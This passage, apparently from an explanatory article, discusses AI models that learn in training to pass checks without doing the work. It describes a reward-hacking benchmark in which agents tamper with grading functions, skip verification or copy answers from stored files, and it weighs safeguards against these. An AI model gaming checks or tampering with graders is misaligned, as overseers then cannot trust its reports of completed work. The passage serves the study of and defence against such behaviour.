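The habit most likely comes from training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's explanation that a model rewarded in training for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the work. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about reinforcement learning. The check is often an explicit program of the kind that helped to produce reasoning models. If the program tests less than the developers intended, a model trained with it can learn to cheat as well as to reason.

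It is unknown whether training also explains the differences between models. Developers train their models differently and may add different safeguards, and the published rates don't separate the effects of the two. The rates also don't show whether an explicit component made any model behave better. To find out, testers would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the component.

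Such a component would probably prevent some kinds of cheating and miss others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on tasks where they can tamper with the functions that grade them, skip a verification step or infer the answer from information stored alongside the task. A permission rule can make the grading functions read-only, and a program can block further steps until the verification has run. Neither can detect whether the agent worked out its answer or took it from a file it was allowed to read.
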